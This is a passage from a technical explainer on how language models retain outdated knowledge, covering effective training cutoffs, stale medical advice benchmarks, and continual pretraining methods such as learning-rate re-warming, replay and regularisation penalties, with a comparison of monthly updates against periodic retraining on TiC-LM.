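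To estimate this date, Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, then averaged the results for each month after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%. If P(m) is the average for month m, the relative perplexity is:

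r(m) = (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest monthly averages. The effective cutoff is the month in which r(m) reaches zero. The same articles appear in every month, so differences in perplexity come from changes to their text, not from differences in subject. The low point is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating the result as a spread of dates.

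The method found the expected date for three models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, repeated three times. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama, another open model, was trained on data that includes a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of several models for near-copies of the articles, and matched each copy to the closest monthly version of its article. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions earlier than 2023. Many were in Common Crawl, where a snapshot from 2023 can contain versions of an article from as far back as 2016. Some of these copies are on other websites. FalconRW's developers left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, yet the model still best matched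 Wikipedia's versions from around January 2020.

When deduplication misses copies, old text makes up a larger share of the training data. Cheng and colleagues found that standard tools miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so several near-identical old versions of a text can remain alongside a single recent version. But thorough deduplication can also move the effective cutoff earlier. When developers removed duplicates from the Pile, they also removed the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. A model trained on the deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

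The number of copies matters because training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight copies of a page name a town's old mayor and two name the new one. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the copies, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the old name a probability of 0.8. The model will then usually produce the old name, even though the new one was also in its training text.

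### Giving the old answer while holding the new one

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested whether models hold newer answers that they do not normally give. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. The training data for Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022, but the answers from its 70-billion-weight version best matched the correct answers for 2019.

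This model had an F1 score of 17.2 out of 100 when graded against the correct answers for 2022. Adding the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though the questions did not mention a date.

The fine-tuning probably did not teach the model the test answers. Zhao and colleagues chose training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, and they took the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. The gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not shift the model towards recent answers, so the gain did not come from practice with the format.

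When an answer that was correct in any year counted, the model scored 55.9 before fine-tuning and 55.4 after it. It could answer about as many questions as before, but more of its answers were now from 2022. Its score for 2022 alone was still only 27.9, about half of 55.4, so it continued to give older answers to many questions. It may never have learned the newer answers to some of these. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards several years in turn, 2019 again gave the best results, which they attribute to the small amount of text about the most recent years.

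Naming the year in a question is therefore an easy way to check whether a model that gave an outdated answer had learned the newer one. If it then gives the current answer, it probably learned both. If it repeats the old answer, it may not have learned a newer one, although a prompt does not always bring out everything a model has learned.

### Superseded medical advice

Confident but outdated answers are most dangerous where people act on them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The answer relied on higher American thresholds and included no expression of doubt. It did not mention that 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

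Advice can also go out of date when a treatment loses its approval. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this among its examples of stale oncology knowledge, and points out that outdated advice can be harder to detect when a model cites evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

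In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose outdated recommendations. They searched an archive of biomedical papers for guidelines and linked successive versions from the same organisation on the same topic. They then used language models to extract 721 differences between an older version and the latest one, check them, and write a multiple-choice question about each.

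Every question names the year of the guideline it asks about. The options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible alternatives that match neither, and "I don't know". Guan and colleagues asked each question with the options in three different orders, because models tend to favour certain positions. These are the results for four of the 14 models:

| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" | No valid answer |
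|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |

GPT-5's mistakes were mostly recommendations that had once been correct. It chose this superseded advice about five times as often as the two other wrong options combined, whereas random errors would have made it only half as common as those two. GPT-4o's lower accuracy came largely from declining to answer, and it gave superseded advice half as often as GPT-5.

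Accuracy fell steadily as the latest guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear more often in training text because other papers have had years to cite them. This would also explain why a model can miss a guideline published well before its cutoff.

The models had evidently learned many recommendations without reliably linking them to the period when each applied, so their errors were not just a preference for old advice. When asked for the older guideline by year, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when asked for the current one. Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in only 3.64% of cases, and its answers fluctuated irregularly in 78.18%.

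Giving a model a new clinical guideline helps, sometimes a great deal. Days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 hepatitis B guideline, *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five cases written so that the 2015 and 2024 versions called for different treatment. Seven physicians assessed the answers, and agreement with the 2024 guideline rose from 51% to 91% when GPT-4 had access to it.

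Guan and colleagues found smaller effects when the system had to find the guideline itself. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.55%. These results are comparable only with each other, because the starting figure is higher than the 70.69% in their main test. In one failure, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered incorrectly.

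A model may apply only part of a change even when the right text is in its input. For each of 1,709 guideline revisions, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 graded whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the revision required. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but fully applied the revision in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

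Most of these incomplete answers did not repeat the old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers retained outdated content, and common faults included leaving out a condition or overstating the strength of a recommendation. A prompt telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced that share to 4.3%, but did not significantly change how often the model applied the revision in full.

Even a minor omission can keep an answer from counting as fully applying the revision. To check how much these failures mattered, Zeng and colleagues had two clinicians review 300 answers. The sample was chosen to include more difficult cases than usual. Of the 144 answers that did not fully apply the revision, the clinicians judged 61 to be clinically incorrect.

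## How continual pretraining works and what keeps it stable

Placing a current guideline in a model's input can correct one answer, but the weights still hold the old advice. Continual pretraining changes the weights. Because the weights also store everything else the model has learned, training that lowers the loss on new text can raise it on old text. The main ways to limit this forgetting are taking smaller training steps and mixing old text into the new training data, which is called replay.

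### One update, step by step

An update to a base model usually has six steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint to start from, either the finished base model or a copy saved earlier in pretraining.
2. Gather and filter the new text. The tokenizer usually stays the same, because the model learned its weights for that vocabulary.
3. Set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and plan how it will rise and fall during the update.
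4. Mix in older text as replay.
5. Train on the mixture, tracking the loss on held-out samples of both old and new text.
6. Repeat the post-training.

When filtering their web text, Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each month but, by default, not across months. Removing them across months could delete the pages an update needs, because a page with one changed fact closely resembles its older version.

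### Why the learning rate matters

For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. In its simplest form, a training step is:

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Most pretraining runs raise η briefly at the start, which is called warm-up, and then lower it along a cosine curve:

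η(f) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos πf)

The fraction f runs from 0 at the start of the decay to 1 at the end. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, both common values, the learning rate is 0.000165 halfway through. Large steps early on reduce the loss quickly, and small steps at the end reduce it further by letting the weights settle.

A model finishes training at a learning rate about a tenth of the peak. If an update continues at that rate, the model may learn little from the new text. Raising the rate again is called re-warming, and then lowering it a second time is called re-decay.

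Gupta, Thérien and colleagues tested this in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) on Pythia, an open model with 410 million weights trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued its training without replay on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. In separate runs, they raised the learning rate to 0.5, 1 or 2 times its original peak and then decayed it. Higher peaks led to a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher loss on the Pile. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference, although starting at the full rate caused a brief spike in the loss.

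All three re-warmed models ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. The model trained from scratch never saw the Pile, so this was not a comparison with full retraining on both datasets.

Re-warming the learning rate helped only in a long update. During the first 100 billion tokens, a constant learning rate gave the lowest loss on SlimPajama, but after 200 billion even the model trained from scratch did better. Gupta and colleagues had reported in an earlier abstract that a constant rate without warm-up worked best for both old and new text, but that result covered only the first 50 billion tokens.

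Re-warming also raises the loss temporarily when the training data stays the same. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues took a model trained on the Pile, re-warmed its learning rate to the original peak and continued training on the Pile. The model's loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1, compared with up to 0.35 when they continued with SlimPajama instead. This suggests that the higher learning rate alone caused a little under a third of the temporary rise seen with SlimPajama.

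Re-warming did not help a much more thoroughly trained model. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA took a 15-billion-weight model that had trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. Every schedule that included a warm-up lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. The best schedule started at the learning rate where pretraining had ended, 0.000045, and decayed to a hundredth of that.

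Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues' update was about as long as the original pretraining, while Parmar and colleagues' was less than 4% as long. Parmar and colleagues also used mostly the same sources as in the pretraining, so their model had less unfamiliar material to learn.

### Schedules for repeated updates

A developer who updates a model every month would have to re-warm the learning rate every month, which does some harm each time. To avoid this, Ibrahim and colleagues tested infinite learning rate schedules. The rate rises once, falls to a moderate level and stays there for as long as new text arrives. To release a model, the developer quickly lowers the rate to a small value. The next update starts from a copy saved just before that drop.

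The saved copy is a worse model than the released one, because much of the improvement comes at the end, when the learning rate drops. *Beyond Cosine Decay*, a study of such schedules, reports that this final drop lowers the loss dramatically. But the saved copy's learning rate is still high enough for it to learn from new text.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models with 405 million weights on three successive portions of SlimPajama, each of 100 billion tokens. The infinite schedules performed about as well as repeated re-warming and caused negligible forgetting from one portion to the next. However, all three portions came from the same collection, so the test does not show how well the schedules work when the text changes. The researchers also warn that models may learn less well over many updates if the constant phase is long.

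Other evidence supports starting from a checkpoint whose learning rate has not fully decayed. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models whose learning rates had decayed by different amounts. Those with less decay reached a lower loss on the new text, with or without re-warming. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit in starting from earlier checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also trained on less text. It seems to help to start from a model that has trained for a long time but has not yet gone through the final decay.

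A third approach is to re-warm to a lower peak each round. Li and colleagues, who updated models every month, took each round's peak from a single cosine curve that spanned all the rounds. They call this an autoregressive schedule. It reduced forgetting compared with a fixed peak, but the models also learned less from the newest month. Gupta and colleagues point out that after enough rounds of reductions, the learning rate becomes too small for the model to learn much.

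When Li and colleagues used the same peak learning rate in every monthly round, 0.0001 worked best, one-thirtieth of the peak in the initial pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues advise returning to about the original peak. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their own rounds being shorter and more frequent.

### Replay

With replay, each training step uses the loss on both old and new text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

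In a series of monthly updates, the developer has to decide how much of each update to spend on the current month. If the update for month t has a budget of B tokens, and a is the share for new text, Li and colleagues divide it as follows:

current month: a · B

each earlier month: (1 − a)/(t − 1) · B

They tested two main settings for a, the share of the budget that goes to new text. With a = 1/t, every month gets an equal share, so in the hundredth month, new text gets 1% and so does each of the 99 earlier months. With a = 1/2, new text gets 50% and each of those 99 months gets about 0.5%.

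In Li and colleagues' smaller runs, each monthly update had about 970 million tokens. By month 100, the first setting, which gives every month an equal share, leaves fewer than 10 million of these for new text. The second setting leaves about 485 million. Equal shares therefore protect old material well at first, but leave fewer tokens for new text as the archive grows.

### Replay compared with full retraining

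Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much replay an update needs. They trained models with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text, raising the learning rate back to its original peak. Replayed text replaced some of the new text, so every update on the same collection needed the same amount of computing. They compared the updated models with a model trained from scratch on the Pile and the new collection together.

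Before the updates, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. Afterwards, the losses were as follows:

| Share of replay | Update on SlimPajama: Pile loss | Update on SlimPajama: SlimPajama loss | Update on German: Pile loss | Update on German: German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
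| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, the update on SlimPajama raised perplexity on the Pile by about 31%, and the update on German quadrupled it. Even 1% replay removed more than half of the increase in loss in both cases and had almost no effect on learning the new text. The German update needed far more replay to bring the loss on the Pile close to the retrained model's. With 25% replay, the losses were 2.33 on the Pile and 1.16 on German, and their average equalled the retrained model's.

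Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the SlimPajama update on a model with about 10 billion weights, using 5% replay. The updated model had an average loss of 1.89, against 1.87 for the retrained one. The updated model was slightly better on SlimPajama but worse on the Pile, where its loss was 1.79 against 1.72, so its perplexity there was about 7% higher.

The two large models also had similar average accuracy on benchmarks, at 47.68% and 48.00%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, the updated model scored 28.79% and the retrained one 37.78%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect this gap reflects the limited amount of training text. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

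The SlimPajama update processed half as many tokens as retraining, and the German update processed 40% as many. These savings apply only if the developer already has the first model. A developer starting with nothing processes 600 billion tokens whether training takes one run or two.

None of this directly shows how well a model can be kept up to date. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, the text changed by source or language, not by date. SlimPajama is about three years newer than the Pile and probably contains newer pages, but it also differs in its filtering and mix of sources. Parmar and colleagues mostly reused their original sources.

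### What replay preserves

Replay can preserve outdated facts as well as correct ones. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when old and new text contain different answers to the same question. Training without replay moves the model towards the new answer, while training with replay moves it towards a mixture of both, in proportion to their shares of the training text. That is useful when both answers are correct, but if the replayed pages still name a former prime minister as the current one, the model will keep giving that name some probability.

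A developer could reduce this problem by choosing more carefully what to replay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a method that replays more of the kinds of knowledge a model is losing fastest. In an update of Nemotron-12B, an NVIDIA model, on German text, the method sampled a category more often the more a model without replay had forgotten it. The results matched or improved on the best trade-offs from fixed shares of replay. But the method does not by itself distinguish facts that are still true from those that ought to be forgotten.

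Replay also requires access to the old text. The developer may have had to delete some of it, and outsiders who update an open model often never had it. *Replay on Demand* uses substitute text. For Qwen3.5, an open model whose pretraining data is not public, the researchers replayed NVIDIA's data.

Replay also lets a developer use a higher learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models, with 6 million weights, first on English and then on Spanish. A high rate during the Spanish training made the models forget more English, but replay prevented that extra forgetting, so the models could use the high rate and reach the target loss on Spanish much sooner. This may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

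Replay may even help a model learn the new material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Kotha and Liang (2026) in which replaying general text made learning from the target text up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, more replay left the loss on new text unchanged or raised it slightly.

### Two penalties on change

Another way to limit forgetting is to add a term to the loss that penalizes the updated model for moving too far from the old one. Li and colleagues tested two established methods of this kind.

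Learning without Forgetting, or LwF, compares what the old and new models predict:

total loss = loss on new text + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. LwF can compare the two models on the new text itself, so it needs no archive. But when a sentence names a new prime minister, the old model still gives the former one a higher probability, and the penalty pulls the new model back towards that answer.

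Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, acts on the weights instead:

total loss = loss on new text + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on old text depend on that weight. If F is 100 times larger for one weight than another, changing the first by the same amount adds a penalty 100 times as large. The update therefore mostly changes weights that mattered less for the old text.

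Both penalties take more memory and time because the training system has to keep extra copies of model-sized data. EWC also treats each weight separately, although a network's behaviour depends on how its weights act together. In Li and colleagues' 114-month test, neither method prevented forgetting as well as replay.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with Reptile, a method that trains on a few batches and then moves the weights only part of the way towards where that training would have left them. This favours changes that suit several batches at once. When models were trained on English, then French, then German, the larger ones using both replay and Reptile adapted best without losing what they had learned.

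### Predicting how an update will go

Testing every combination of learning rate and replay on a large model would take more compute than the update itself. Researchers therefore look for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the results of larger or longer training runs from those of small or short ones.

Wang and colleagues fitted such a formula to models with between 106 million and 1.7 billion weights. They trained the models on FineWeb and then on Knowledge-Pile, a collection focused on knowledge-rich pages. The formula predicts the loss at any step of the update as the sum of two parts. The first is the loss the model would have had if it had continued on the old text. The second is the effect of switching to new text:

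ΔL = B · (1 − (1 + E · S)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and B, E and β are fitted constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 0.4, β is 0.5 and E · S has reached 3. The switch has then added 0.2 to the loss on old text. After five times as much training, it has added 0.3, and it can never add more than 0.4, so most of the damage comes early.

This second part did not depend on the model's size or on which checkpoint the update started from. It was larger when the new text differed more from the old, and smaller with more replay. Because the first part keeps falling as training continues, the loss on old text can rise at first and later recover. But if the original pretraining was very thorough or the new text is very different, the loss does not return to its starting level however long the update runs.

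The best settings also depend on how much the developer values old text relative to new. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the best peak learning rate is lower when old text matters more. They tested the formula on Llama 3.2 1B, an open model whose training data is undisclosed, using RedPajama in place of the original text. The formula still fitted the loss closely.

*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the learning rate and batch size for a given checkpoint. The method measures the checkpoint's loss on the new text and estimates how much compute a model trained from scratch on that text would need to reach the same loss. It then adds the compute planned for the update and finds the best settings for that total using curves fitted to models with 100 million and 500 million weights.

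They tested the predictions in 55-billion-token updates of two larger models. The first had 8 billion weights. The second was a mixture-of-experts model, which used only 3 billion of its weights for each token. For the first, the predicted learning rate of 0.00005 gave an average benchmark score of 51.3. A slightly lower rate gave 51.0, but one ten times higher gave 47.6. For the second, a rate five times the predicted one reduced the score from 57.9 to 50.8. A rate that is somewhat too low seems to do much less harm than one that is far too high.

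The estimate of equivalent computing does not measure how much a model knows. For the 8-billion-weight model, the estimate was only a third of the computing used for the update, even though the model had already trained on 6 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the update's 55 billion. The update's tokens were also general web text, mathematics and code, not text from a later period, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

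### Updates by model developers

Developers have used these methods on large models, though often to add skills rather than update knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek built a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from its general model, DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek took a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 30% of which were replay. The new model was much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

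Parmar and colleagues give a fuller account of NVIDIA's experiments with its 15-billion-weight model. The only new material was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers; the rest came from the pretraining sources. The model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 54.3% when the questions appeared only in the last 50 billion of the 300 billion tokens, compared with 53.4% when they were in the mixture throughout. In the final recipe, the mixture changes once the learning rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value.

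This recipe raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 56.1%. Continuing on the original mixture for the same number of tokens raised it only to 51.5%, so the choice of text and learning rate accounted for most of the gain. Extending the update to a trillion tokens raised accuracy only to 56.8%, which Parmar and colleagues attribute to repeating the same documents. They did not retrain a model from scratch for comparison.

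## Continual pretraining against periodic retraining on ten years of web text

A developer can keep a model current for years by updating it repeatedly or by periodically training a new one. Ibrahim and colleagues compared one update with retraining after a single large change of source or language. But web text changes a little every month, and small losses could build up over a hundred updates. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues built TiC-LM, a benchmark of 114 monthly collections of Common Crawl text from May 2013 to July 2024.

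### One model updated 113 times

That period spans 135 calendar months, but the benchmark has text for only 114 of them. Li and colleagues held out some text from each of these months for testing. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, and the results below are for the larger size.

Every updated model began with a first round of training on text from May 2013, which used half of the total token budget. The other half was split equally among the remaining 113 months. In the larger runs, which used 440 billion tokens, the first round had 220 billion and each monthly update had about 1.95 billion. The smaller runs used half as many tokens at each stage.

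Most developers who begin updating a model today have an easier starting point than TiC-LM did, because their model has usually been trained on many years of text. In TiC-LM, at least half of the final model's training data came from a single month eleven years earlier, so all the later text had to come from the small monthly updates.

The alternative was a series of seven models, each trained from scratch on text up to its cutoff date. The cutoffs were about two years apart, and the last was July 2024. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens, including 220 billion for the July 2024 model.

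### Training months against test months

Li and colleagues recorded the scores for a series of models in a matrix. Each row is a model trained up to a certain month, and each column is the held-out text of one month. They scored only twelve of the 114 versions of an updated model, one for each January from 2014 to 2024 and the final one from July 2024.

To allow for differences in difficulty between months, Li and colleagues subtracted the loss of the retrained July 2024 model on the same text. If L(i, j) is the loss on month j of a model trained up to month i, and L*(j) is the loss of the July 2024 model on month j, the regret is:

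R(i, j) = L(i, j) − L*(j)

A regret of zero means that a model predicts that month's text as well as the July 2024 model does, and a negative one means that it does better. The following matrix, with invented numbers, shows how this works for three versions of an updated model:

| Trained up to | Test text from 2014 | Test text from 2019 | Test text from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
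| 2019 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Three averages summarise it:

- In-distribution regret is the average along the diagonal, where the model has just trained on text from the test month. Here it is about 0.017.
- Backward regret is the average below the diagonal, where the test text is older than the model's latest training text. Here it is 0.06. A high value is a sign of forgetting.
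- Forward regret is the average above the diagonal, where the test text is newer than anything the model has trained on. Here it is about 0.173.

Regret resembles the excess loss that Thomas and colleagues used, but every column has the same control, a model trained on text from the whole period. Forward regret is high for any method of updating, because the 2014 version of a model cannot match the control on text from 2020, which only the control has trained on.

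### Results for the 3-billion-weight models

The best balance came from a run that spent half of each month's tokens on replay and lowered the peak learning rate from month to month, which is the autoregressive schedule. The table compares it with the retrained series and with a smaller run that gave every month so far an equal share of each update:

| Method | Total tokens | Backward regret | In-distribution regret | Forward regret |
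|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, half replay, falling peak rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Monthly updates, equal shares for all months | 220 billion | 0.023 | 0.074 | 0.178 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

On older text, the larger updated run and the retrained series performed about equally well. On text from the current month, perplexity was about 1.6% higher than the July 2024 model's for the updated run and about 3.8% higher for the retrained series. On later text, it was about 17% higher for the updated run and 18% higher for the retrained series. Neither method did much to keep models from going out of date.

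Performance on older text depended mostly on replay. In runs without it, backward regret reached 0.082, or about 8.5% higher perplexity, which is a modest loss after 113 updates. By comparison, a single update without replay raised perplexity on the Pile by about 31% in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

Monthly web crawls probably cause less forgetting because they already contain a lot of old text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* reports that only about 30–40% of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 crawls it used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, though the pages may have changed since. Because Li and colleagues kept duplicates from different months, these repeated pages worked as unplanned replay. The proportion of new addresses may have been different in earlier years.

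In the equal-share run, too much replay left very little of each later update for new text. In-distribution regret was 0.074, so even on text from its own month, the current version of this model had a perplexity about 7.7% higher than the July 2024 model's.

### The compute behind the factor of 2.6

Li and colleagues' headline claim is that updating can reach a loss comparable to retraining with 2.6 times less computing. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of open Portuguese language models, gives the standard estimate for such comparisons:

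C = 6 · N · D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed, counting those from both pretraining and later updates. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training system calculates the gradient. For the two methods, this gives:

monthly updates: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (4.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹

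retrained series: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.16 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²²

The second figure is 2.6 times the first. The models are the same size, so the ratio is simply that of the tokens.

An earlier benchmark for models that match images with text produced a similar figure. Garg's *TiC-CLIP* used 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 and found that continuing from the last checkpoint with replay took 2.5 times less compute than retraining from scratch.

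The number of tokens that updating saves depends on how many up-to-date models the developer needs along the way. A developer who wanted only the July 2024 model could have trained it once on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the larger updated run used. That run used fewer tokens than the retrained series because the series includes seven models. Retraining every month, at the same average of 166 billion tokens per model, would take about 19 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the larger updated run.

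For a developer who already has a recent model, the number of tokens needed for the next update matters more than the total. One more monthly update in the larger run takes 1.95 billion tokens, while retraining at the size of the July 2024 model takes 220 billion, about as many as 113 updates. This is the strongest economic argument for continual pretraining, but it holds only while the updated model remains a good starting point.

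None of these figures include filtering text, storing the archive, trying out learning rates, repeating the post-training or testing each new version. The last two could add more to the total when updates are frequent, because the developer has to do both after every update.

### How close the two methods are

The retrained series is often out of date by design. Just before a new model is trained, the latest one is almost two years old, and the in-distribution average includes tests on text it has never trained on. The July 2024 model has zero regret on every month because it is compared with itself. If the earlier retrained models also had regret near zero on the months they trained on, most of the series' average regret of 0.037 comes from the wait between models.

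The monthly updates beat a retrained series that was partly out of date, so the result is stronger evidence about how often to release a model than about which training method is better. The test does not show that the updates would beat a model retrained the same month. Including the delay between retrainings is still reasonable, because users of a model retrained every two years do experience it.

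The updated model also had twice as much training by July 2024, with 440 billion tokens against 220 billion for the retrained model of that date. When the updated models were limited to 220 billion tokens, they did worse than the retrained ones. The equal-share run had a backward regret of 0.023 against −0.003 for the retrained series, so its perplexity on older text was about 2.6% higher, and it was also worse on current and later text. With equal training, then, retraining produced the better model. Updating caught up because it saves enough computing to allow extra training.

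Part of the gap at equal tokens may come from the large first round. A model that uses half its training tokens on May 2013 has fewer left for the rest of the period than one whose training is spread across all of it. Updating a model first trained on a wider range of dates might therefore work better than TiC-LM suggests. TiC-LM did not test this, because all its updated models started from the same month.

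Backward regret also counts poor prediction of any old page against a model, even if the page's facts have since changed. A model that scores near zero still predicts old text well, but some of what it has retained may be false.

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

Li and colleagues also tested the models on text with known dates about particular subjects. The noun-perplexity figure of up to 45% comes from the tests on Wikipedia articles. Other tests used questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and from a similar site for mathematics. The rest used the documentation for successive releases of two Python libraries, NumPy for numerical calculation and PyTorch for building neural networks.

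Replaying old web pages during training improved the results on mathematics and NumPy but worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, probably because these subjects change at different rates and the pages about them appeared at different times. NumPy was already well established in 2013, and an explanation of how to solve a quadratic equation is as useful now as it was then. For these subjects, replay gives the model more training on material that is still correct.

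Replaying text from 2013 leaves fewer training tokens for recent pages, which matter more for PyTorch and Stack Overflow. PyTorch did not exist in 2013, so text from the earliest months contains nothing about it. Stack Overflow did, but many of its questions concern particular tools and versions, and newer crawls cover the ones programmers use now.

Replay is essential to avoid forgetting on general web text, but a developer whose users mostly ask about fast-moving software may prefer less of it, even if average performance is worse. A single share of replay for the whole collection is a compromise between subjects. Developers could instead vary the share by subject, for instance by replaying a lot of mathematics and very little old programming advice.

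Retraining also kept an advantage on NumPy documentation and on standard benchmarks whose answers do not depend on the date, even over the larger updated run, which had a lower loss on current web text. Two models can therefore have similar average losses but different abilities. For example, the two large models that Ibrahim and colleagues compared had similar average losses but different MMLU scores.

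### When an existing model becomes a poor starting point

Long training can make a model slower to improve on new material. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on web text, then continued on code or mathematics. They described the final loss on the new material with this formula:

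L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ · log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the update. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. More original training makes the first factor smaller, so the update starts from a lower loss, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token of the update helps less.

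Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponent is −0.10 for a lightly trained model and −0.05 for a heavily trained one. Making the update ten times longer then removes about 21% of the lightly trained model's reducible loss and about 11% of the heavily trained model's. The heavily trained model's lead shrinks, though it may still be ahead.

Two common remedies did not remove the effect. One made replay a quarter of the update, and the other started the update from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed. Liew and Kato also found that heavily trained models had larger gradients during the update, which may mean that their weights are harder to adjust.

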